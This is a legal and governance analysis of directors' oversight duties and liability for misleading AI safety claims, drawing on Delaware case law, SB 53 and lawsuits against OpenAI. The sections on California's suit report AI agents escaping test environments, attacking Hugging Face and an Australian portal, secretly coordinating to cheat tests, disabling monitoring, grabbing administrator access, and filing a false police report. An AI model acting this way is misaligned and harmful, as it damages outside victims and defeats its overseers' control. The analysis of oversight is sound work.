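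A lower court dismissed Marchand's claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and regular inspections, and its managers reported to the board on operations, so the judge thought Marchand was complaining that an existing system had worked badly. The Supreme Court disagreed, because those systems belonged to management and none of them required anyone to report on food safety to the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule that managers must pass on important safety reports. Strine called food safety "mission critical" for a company with one product. He wrote that the duty would be "a chimera" if general discussion of operations were enough to meet it, because managers discuss operations at every board meeting.

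The court decided only that Marchand could go on with his case, not that the directors had acted in bad faith. In 2021 a judge used similar reasoning to let a claim over aircraft safety proceed against Boeing's directors.

Like Blue Bell's laboratory, an AI company's internal review panel, such as OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, could do excellent work without the directors learning anything from it, unless someone had to report its decisions to them. OpenAI and Anthropic now both have board committees for safety, so a shareholder would struggle to argue that either company has no oversight system at all. The shareholder would more likely have to show that the directors ignored a warning.

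Courts may not treat an AI safety review as they treated food safety in the Blue Bell case. The law required Blue Bell to control contamination, whereas many AI safety processes began as a company's own promises. Courts have been more forgiving about business risks, and one dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. Skipping a voluntary review might look more like a business risk, though statutes on public safety claims can turn some promises into legal obligations. The comparison with Blue Bell is closer for OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI, than for Alphabet.

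### When an officer keeps the truth from the board

Delaware's company statute protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report to them. Strine cites *Desimone v. Barrows*, a 2007 case in which managers had intentionally hidden the backdating of share options from the directors' audit committee, and the court dismissed the oversight claim. If a chief executive says that a panel approved three features when it approved one, the directors who believe him probably face little legal risk. The risk grows when someone gives them good reason to doubt him.

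Officers, like directors, owe the company duties of loyalty and care. These include a duty of candour, so officers must not mislead the board about matters it has to decide. In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery added to these duties in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, reasoning that relevant information reaches directors only through the officers who manage the company day to day.

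Shareholders sued David Fairhurst, who ran McDonald's personnel department from 2015. His job was to provide a "safe and respectful workplace", according to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*, and the company dismissed him for cause in 2019. Millard, Frank and colleagues, in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*, report that the shareholders accused him of consciously ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster, again the judge, held that officers also owe a duty of oversight. LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief* describes this as a duty to try to gather information within their own area, and to deal with warning signs or report them upward. As with directors, liability requires bad faith.

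A head of safety who knew that a model had skipped its review and deliberately said nothing could therefore breach this duty without making a false statement. By her own account, Murati checked Altman's claim about the lawyers and took her concerns to a director, which is what the duty requires.

Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the whole suit on 1 March, about five weeks after the shareholders' initial success. A claim against an officer belongs to the company, so the board ordinarily decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can take over only if they show that asking the board would be futile because too few directors could decide impartially. The McDonald's shareholders couldn't show this, so their claim against Fairhurst failed (Duane Morris, *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's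 Former Executive*, 2023).

Marchand did pass this test in his claim against Blue Bell's managers, because of a director named W.J. Rankin. Rankin owed his career to the Kruse family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. He had once voted against Paul Kruse's wishes on whether one person should be both chairman and chief executive, but the Supreme Court said that suing a man is a much bigger step than voting against him. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an AI company's director who owes his career or fortune to its founder.

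### Public benefit corporations and charities

Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI Group or Anthropic, have more freedom than those of an ordinary company and face hardly any more legal risk. Delaware's statute treats them as having properly balanced the interests they must consider if they were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve their decision. They could dismiss a popular chief executive for misstating a safety test, accept a fall in the share price, and defend the decision on public interest grounds.

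Under the statute, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance; the public cannot. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50, $2 million buys about 18,000 shares, which a wealthy individual could afford. In an unlisted company, the threshold is 2%. For OpenAI, that would be about $17 billion at its $852 billion valuation, so even Sutskever would need other shareholders to join him. A smaller shareholder can still bring an ordinary oversight claim, which has no such threshold, though the board may be able to block it.

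A charity's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, since it has no shareholders. Usually only the attorney general and the charity's other directors can enforce those duties. Users and employees ordinarily can't, and a donor's right to sue is often in dispute. The nine people who sit on the boards of both OpenAI's charity and its company therefore owe two sets of duties. If they ignored evidence that Altman had misreported a safety review, shareholders might never sue, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California could still ask whether they had neglected the charity's mission.

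### Two employees report a skipped review

Suppose two senior employees tell an independent director that the company began selling a new model without its safety review, although the chief executive had told the board that the model passed. Neither employee has documents to support the claim, and one was recently passed over for promotion.

The directors can't simply drop the matter, because the duty of oversight concerns warnings like this one, a specific report from two people who were in a position to know. A possible grudge is a reason to check the report rather than ignore it. No statute or ruling sets a method or a deadline. In practice, the directors should get the panel's record from someone other than the chief executive and find out whether the model needs a review now. They should also record their actions in the minutes, because a court will look there first.

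The directors have wide discretion in how to respond. They can suspend the chief executive, reprimand him, change the release rules, hire a law firm or accept his explanation. After the Market Basket ruling, they could probably dismiss him that same day on the word of the two employees, if they honestly believed that was best for the company. Even if lawful, the dismissal might be a poor decision if the panel's record turned up the next morning.

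The directors would be most at risk if they knew of the report and chose not to investigate. Asking the chief executive and accepting a plausible answer would probably be enough to avoid a finding of bad faith the first time, though it would be a weak response. That response would be much harder to defend after a second report. A vote of confidence passed before anyone had read the record would look as bad as the Blue Bell resolution does now. The minutes could also hurt the directors if they gave the wrong reason for doing nothing. An ordinary board might cite fear of disrupting a share sale, but OpenAI's board could not, because of the company's undertakings to the attorneys general.

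Directors who act can also face legal risk, mainly because of their motives. Laster quotes an earlier judge's list of feelings that might lead a director to put himself before the company, including envy, revenge and pride. A director who used the two employees' report to take the chief executive's job, or to help a competitor, could lose the protection of the business judgment rule even if the report was true.

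### Is the duty too weak to matter?

Critics have considerable evidence that directors have little to fear from oversight claims. General Motors' directors won dismissal of one even though customers had died. No oversight case reached trial until Marchand's did in February 2026, eleven years after the outbreak, and by then his estate had taken it over. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very probably win and described proof of bad faith as "seemingly insurmountable". Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that other companies' insurers have often paid for settlements. Directors who settle may therefore pay nothing themselves.

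The trial testimony shows how hard bad faith is to prove. Kruse said that Blue Bell's leaders regularly reviewed food safety inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reported testimony from Andy Kollman, the vice president of operations, that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that Kruse had stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale. If Kollman is right, his account is damning for Kruse. But it could help the other directors, who can say that Kruse hid the problem from them. Marchand's side would answer that the directors never set up a way to find out about such problems.

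Defenders of the duty reply that it influences directors well before any judgment. Marchand obtained Blue Bell's minutes through a shareholder's right to inspect company records, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019) credits those records with getting his claim past dismissal. Blue Bell's directors then had to answer questions in court about what they knew. A related lawsuit had already ended in a $60 million settlement in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025). More recently, a September 2025 ruling let a case proceed against directors and officers of Teligent, a drug maker, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026).

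One argument for keeping the standard low is that directors who risked their savings on every mistake might refuse to serve, or might reject any product with an uncertain danger, including every frontier AI model. Delaware also has a commercial reason for caution because it competes with Nevada and Texas for companies. Frank Favia, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, said that a ruling friendly to companies could give the court an edge, and that one that made directors' jobs harder could do the opposite.

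The duty gives boards a strong reason to set up a safety committee and keep minutes, as its defenders say. It does much less to make directors act on what the committee hears, because almost any honest response will satisfy a court. A 2025 change to Delaware law also limited most shareholders' inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so they would now find it harder to uncover a false assurance that a chief executive gave by text message.

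Directors' duty of oversight is weakest when a skipped review has not yet hurt anyone. Shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee a company seek compensation for the company, which has lost nothing if the product sold well. Three people had died and Blue Bell had nearly run out of money before Marchand sued.

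## When is a public safety claim unlawful, and who enforces the law?

A public safety claim is most likely to be unlawful if it misstates a present fact that matters to its audience. Breaking or openly withdrawing a promise is usually lawful, unless the company never meant to keep the promise or kept telling people that it still stood. Prosecutors don't always have to prove that the speaker lied, because under California's consumer law a statement can be unlawful even if the speaker believed it.

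State attorneys general do most of the enforcement, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices across the United States, is investigating the industry. Investors have wider rights to sue once a company sells shares to the public.

### Promises that companies broke or changed

In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to a four-year effort on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team, which OpenAI dissolved in May 2024 after both resigned. Florida's attorney general alleges that safety work received 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, according to Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* (2026), a brief and rather flippant account of the state's lawsuit.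 OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the suit, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*.

The two percentages may be shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, and it has bought much more since. If its total had grown tenfold, a fifth of the old amount would be 2% of the new one, so OpenAI could have kept its promise even if Florida's figure is right. But if Florida is measuring against the 2023 total, OpenAI fell far short.

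Even a large shortfall in the team's computing power would not show misrepresentation without evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended in July 2023, such as a budget from that month that set aside no computing power for the team. A false progress report would be easier to prove because it would misstate a present fact. An example would be an executive saying in early 2024 that the team was getting its full share when it wasn't.

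Anthropic made a claim of the second type when it said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Usage logs could confirm or refute this figure. Even if accurate, it could mislead if the week was unusual, or if Anthropic counted some research it would have done anyway as safety work.

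In version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also dropped a well-known promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under this version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic published the new policy, so the change itself was not a misrepresentation, though people who joined or funded the company because of the promise have good reason to feel let down. An executive would be misrepresenting the policy if they kept assuring customers that the company would always pause when it lacked adequate safeguards.

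Late or missing safety reports are harder to classify. In 2023 Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, described that first release as experimental, and published its report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. Google and OpenAI gave their reasons openly, so critics could dispute them, and failing to publish a report is not a false statement about a company's tests. But a leader at any of the three companies who told the public that every release came with a safety report would have misrepresented the company's practice.

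### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it releases the model. A late report can therefore also violate the law. The developer may weaken its framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

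SB 53 also bans a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. A developer above the revenue threshold may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own framework. The ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

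This exception applies only if the speaker acted both in good faith and reasonably, so SB 53 still covers lies and careless errors. A chief executive who says that a model passed its biological weapons tests, because the head of testing showed him a report that later proved wrong, would probably qualify. One who sincerely believed the claim but never asked anybody would not, because he acted in good faith but not reasonably.

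SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model that nobody is properly supervising, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A false claim that a chatbot gives sound medical advice would fall outside SB 53, though ordinary consumer law might cover it.

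Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. One fine would have little effect on a company of OpenAI's size. A court's finding that the company misled the public about catastrophic risk would do more damage, because customers and regulators would remember it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow SB 53 closely, but it is stricter in places. Large developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, while California ordinarily allows 15 days. New York's attorney general can sue developers that make false statements or fail to report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers,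 which could give New York the specialist staff that an attorney general's office may lack.

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level and said that OpenAI had not applied them.

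Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework. According to the company, the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

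OpenAI published its interpretation at release, so this looks more like a dispute about what the framework requires than a concealed breach. The good-faith exception could well protect a statement that the model complied. But a company that writes its own rules shouldn't have every ambiguity resolved in its favor. The best evidence would be how OpenAI staff read the clause before they knew a model was about to trigger it. If internal drafts or earlier decisions treated high cyber risk alone as sufficient, the later reading would look like an excuse.

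### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is a much larger case, and its caption does not cite SB 53. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state over cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. The allegations are made on "information and belief", the usual phrase for facts that a plaintiff has yet to prove.

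Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI gives its released models safeguards but deliberately omits or removes them in some experiments, so the public depended on the controls around the tests. In July 2026, hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks largely without human direction) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days.

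Much of the evidence against the assurance comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. At a security conference in August, the company said that agents had used a secret message board throughout May and June to swap ideas for cheating on a test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staff noticed one escape and cleaned up the system, but the agents escaped again two days later, unnoticed. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

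These facts are hard to reconcile with constant oversight. The first escape is also important evidence of what OpenAI knew. Someone who gave the assurance before the escape may have believed that the controls worked, but someone who knew of the escape and repeated the assurance would be much closer to lying. A court would therefore need the exact words and date of each statement, and the name of the person who approved it.

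Other incidents make it less likely that the July attack was a freak accident. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier cases that California cites, involving the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In another case, agents obtained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. Bonta also pointed to an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

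California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It may still have been investigating some of the others or may have thought them trivial, so the gap doesn't prove deception. But on 16 September it had published a policy of leaning towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", as Mint reported. If OpenAI understood the undisclosed incidents by then and withheld them as unimportant, it was not following its policy. If it also let people think the 27 were the full list, the omission would be a misrepresentation.

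### What California has to prove

The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in everyday speech. The state must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any particular person believed it. The law also lacks the good-faith exception in SB 53. Bonta may have chosen the older law partly for this reason, and partly because he can challenge careless testing as unfair without having to fit it into SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

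OpenAI could argue that remarks about its research are not advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument and allowed a man to sue over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Buyers may care how a company makes its products, and the same reasoning could apply to how an AI company tests its models. OpenAI might do better by arguing that a phrase such as "strict control" is too vague to be true or false. "Constant oversight" is easier to test, because it is false if nobody was watching the agents at a given hour.

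The nuisance claim does not require a false statement. California argues that unsafe testing threatens the public, and that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of the tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta could therefore lose on deception and still obtain an order that changes how OpenAI works. A win on nuisance alone would do little to help a board decide whether its chief executive misled people.

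The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents and two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading communications instead. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

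OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every large AI company has found. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he told reporters that since the attack the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes an August statement in which OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. Greg Brockman said the company moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, TheWrap reported.

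OpenAI has a reasonable point about other companies, since NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have reported similar break-ins. Earlier in November several advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together under the Unfair Competition Law. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges among other things that an AI agent filed a false report with the Philadelphia police, and cites a news story that attributes the report to an Anthropic model. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property.

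But most of Pusateri's reply is about what OpenAI did after July, while the deception claim is about what it told the public before then. Other companies' escapes don't make OpenAI's assurance true. If anything, a company that knew the whole industry had this problem had less reason to promise constant oversight. The later disclosures count in OpenAI's favour when a court or a board considers whether it tried to hide the problem.

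The two sides also disagree about the investigation. The Vanguard USA reports that Bonta served a subpoena in September and that the state says it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted documents. California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, which whistleblower rules address. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate if the briefings were frequent but short on detail.

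Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened", because each side can demand documents from the other. That accounting could matter more to OpenAI's directors than the penalties. Internal messages might show whether Sam Altman or another executive knew of the earlier escapes when the company described its controls. If OpenAI settles early, the public may never see those messages, but its directors can ask for them now without waiting for a court.

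### The Australian breach and the other regulators

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. California cites the breach as evidence against OpenAI's statement that it has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. In their complaint, the advocacy groups cite news reports dated 23 September, about three months after the breach and two months after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack.

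Whether the late notice was misleading depends on when OpenAI learned of the Australian breach. Its staff missed the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told them, so they may not have known about the Australian breach in June either. If they discovered it in September while going through old records, the delay reflects poor monitoring rather than concealment. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. If staff knew about the Australian breach by then, and the report gave readers the impression that Hugging Face was the only outside victim, leaving the breach out would be misleading.

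SB 53 may not have required a report to California on either incident. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' secret message board might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that it did not show that much added risk. A company can therefore comply with the reporting rule and still leave the public with a badly incomplete picture.

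On 4 August, 15 attorneys general from other states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told Altman to preserve all records of the attack and warned that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). They noted in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 "attacker actions". An order to preserve records is a modest step, but it makes deleting embarrassing messages legally risky.

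The FTC's inquiry, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, covers the whole industry. Myrow describes it as following the Hugging Face attack, though Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" practices and, like California's, doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can impose an order that lasts for many years and then seek heavy penalties for each breach. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years, so a board with doubts about its chief executive shouldn't count on the FTC to resolve them.

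### What changes once the public can buy shares

Federal securities law bans fraud in any sale of shares, including private sales to venture capitalists. A public offering adds stricter duties. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and, since November 2026, Anthropic are publicly listed. TheWrap reported that OpenAI had ruled out listing in 2026, citing safety concerns.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is the most important rule for a first sale of shares. Buyers can sue the company, without having to prove that anyone lied, if the registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. They can recover at most the amount the shares have fallen below the offer price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, so buyers have no loss to claim under Section 11 while the shares trade above that price.

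Later statements, such as an interview or a blog post, come mainly under Rule 10b-5. Investors who sue under it must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth, that they relied on the statement, and that the truth cost them money when it came out. An undisclosed gap in safety testing may never move the share price, and if it doesn't, investors have no case, however badly the chief executive misled them.

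Courts rarely let investors sue over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, once wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. No test could prove this false, and a sensible investor would not buy shares because of it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a health insurer that had told investors it had policies to ensure compliance with the law. The judges thought the statements were too generic to rely on, even though regulators had found serious failings.

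An AI company that says it "takes safety seriously" would probably win for the same reason. It would be more exposed if it falsely said that outside experts had tested every model for at least 30 days before release. Opinions fall between these two. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker hides something about its basis. "We believe this model is safe" implies that somebody has checked. If the safety team had objected the day before, investors would have a decent case.

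Warnings also protect a company, and Anthropic's registration statement contains many. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page document is about risks. Anthropic concedes that models may recognise when it is testing them, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also says it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. An investor who read this could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised safe models. Mowshowitz thinks the document still downplays the danger a good deal, but a disagreement about emphasis is not enough for a lawsuit.

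A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. Alphabet found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that exposed users' private data, but kept telling investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeal court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic warns that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems. Some models had already done so, but the company had announced this in July, so buyers would struggle to show that it had hidden this from them.

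### Does the leader pay, or only the company?

California sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unnamed defendants whom it can identify later, but it did not name Altman. Florida named him in the suit it filed on 1 June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* says the state wants to hold him personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", and that one of the ten counts is fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida is also seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's suit is mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, whereas California's is about testing. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve it.

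The table compares the main laws.

| Law | Who can sue | What they must show about the speaker | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The attorney general | No intent, but a reasonable statement in good faith is exempt | The company |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The attorney general | Broadly as in California | The company |
| Unfair Competition Law (California) | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | Nothing, if the statement was likely to deceive | The company, and individuals who took part |
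| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC | Nothing, for an order against the company | The company, and sometimes individuals who controlled the practice |
| Section 11 (share offerings) | Buyers of the shares | Nothing, for the company | The company, its directors, the executives who signed and the underwriting banks |
| Rule 10b-5 (any sale of shares) | Investors; the securities regulator can also enforce it | Knowledge or recklessness in a private suit | The company, and the person who made the statement |

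Regulators occasionally pursue chief executives personally. In 2022 the FTC took action against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, over security failures that exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. The order against Rellas also applies at other companies he may run. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Elon Musk of misleading investors by tweeting that he had "funding secured" to buy out Tesla's shareholders. Musk settled without admitting or denying the allegations. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he stepped down as chairman for three years but remained chief executive. A jury later found him not liable in a suit investors brought over the same tweets.

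These cases are exceptions. If only the company pays, the penalty falls on its shareholders, and at OpenAI a charity owns about a quarter of the shares. The executive who made the false statement may lose nothing unless the directors cut his pay or dismiss him, which leaves much of the personal punishment to them. They may be reluctant to act while the case is open, because disciplining him for a statement the company's lawyers are defending would embarrass the company. They can still have their own lawyers investigate in the meantime.

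Personal liability would give a chief executive a stronger reason to check his facts, but it would also give him a private interest in how the company defends itself. He might want to settle quickly to keep his messages out of court, or to fight on when a settlement would suit everyone else. The board should therefore take charge of the company's defence and make sure he has a separate lawyer.

Section 11 gives directors the most direct reason to test what a chief executive tells them, because it can make them personally liable without the proof of bad faith that the duty of oversight requires. An outside director can avoid liability by showing that he investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the registration statement. Anthropic's directors therefore had a personal reason to ask for the evidence behind its safety claims before November's sale. That incentive is strongest around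 an offering and weakens afterward.

Liability also leads cautious lawyers to prefer vague safety claims. Prosecutors and investors can try to prove exact test figures false, but a company that speaks only of its deep commitment to safety is hard to sue. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish specific documents and holding them to what they wrote. The more precise those documents are, the easier it is for a director to notice when the chief executive's account doesn't match them.

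## How can a board find out that it has been misled about safety?

Directors can find out that they have been misled only if some of their information doesn't go through the chief executive. A false report that a panel approved a model reads just like a true one, and a chief executive who controls the board's information can stop directors from hearing from anyone who would contradict it.

The easiest protection is to keep a written record of every safety approval and let directors open it themselves. Employees who know that a review did not happen are also a good source, but the law only partly protects them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 may have made others more cautious. OpenAI has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but they will mostly study its models, and none is specifically assigned to check whether the company's own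 reviews took place.

### Approval records

Murati checked Altman's claim about the lawyers by asking Jason Kwon, and a director reportedly found the problem with the three GPT-4 features by asking for the paperwork. Both checks depended on someone being suspicious enough to ask. A board can make the second check routine by giving its safety committee direct access to the review panel's records, including refusals and any conditions the panel attached.

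To find skipped reviews, a director should start with a list of what the company released, taken from the engineers' own systems, and look for an approval to match each item. Reading only the panel's approvals will probably reveal nothing wrong, because a skipped review leaves no entry. Suppose a company released 40 models and features in a quarter and three had no approval. A director who checked five at random would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one of the three, and one who checked ten would have a 59% chance. Comparing the full lists would catch all three, and an assistant could probably do it in an afternoon.

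Records can be unreliable too. Someone can write an approval after the release and backdate it, so the system should timestamp each entry automatically. A panel can approve a model after a ten-minute discussion, and the record would still show a pass. Management can also keep a model or test off the list by deciding that it doesn't count as a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so a list of public releases would have missed them. The list should also include large internal tests and models that staff use at work.

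### Safety staff, internal auditors and hotlines

A head of safety who regularly meets the outside directors without the chief executive can tell them what a report left out. The meetings need to be scheduled in advance, because a sudden request to see the directors alone would alert everyone that something was wrong. They fail if the chief executive controls the head of safety's pay and job. A board can reduce that risk by requiring its safety committee to approve any decision to hire, dismiss or change the pay of the head of safety. The meetings are little help when the head of safety doesn't know about a problem. If a partner such as Microsoft releases a model without telling the panel, the safety staff may not hear of it before the directors do.

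Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company follows its own procedures. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief and her boss on most matters, asked her to postpone the audit, but she went to the chairman of the directors' audit committee. An AI company's auditors can see that a model has a release date but no approval, even if they know little about testing for biological weapons. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not.

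A confidential reporting line lets employees bypass their managers, but its value depends largely on who reads the reports. If they go to a lawyer who works for the chief executive, a complaint about the chief executive may never reach the board. American law requires a listed company's audit committee to have a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting, but not for complaints about safety. Anonymous reports are hard to investigate because the directors may not be able to ask the sender for details.

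### Which employees the law protects

California's SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another protected employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

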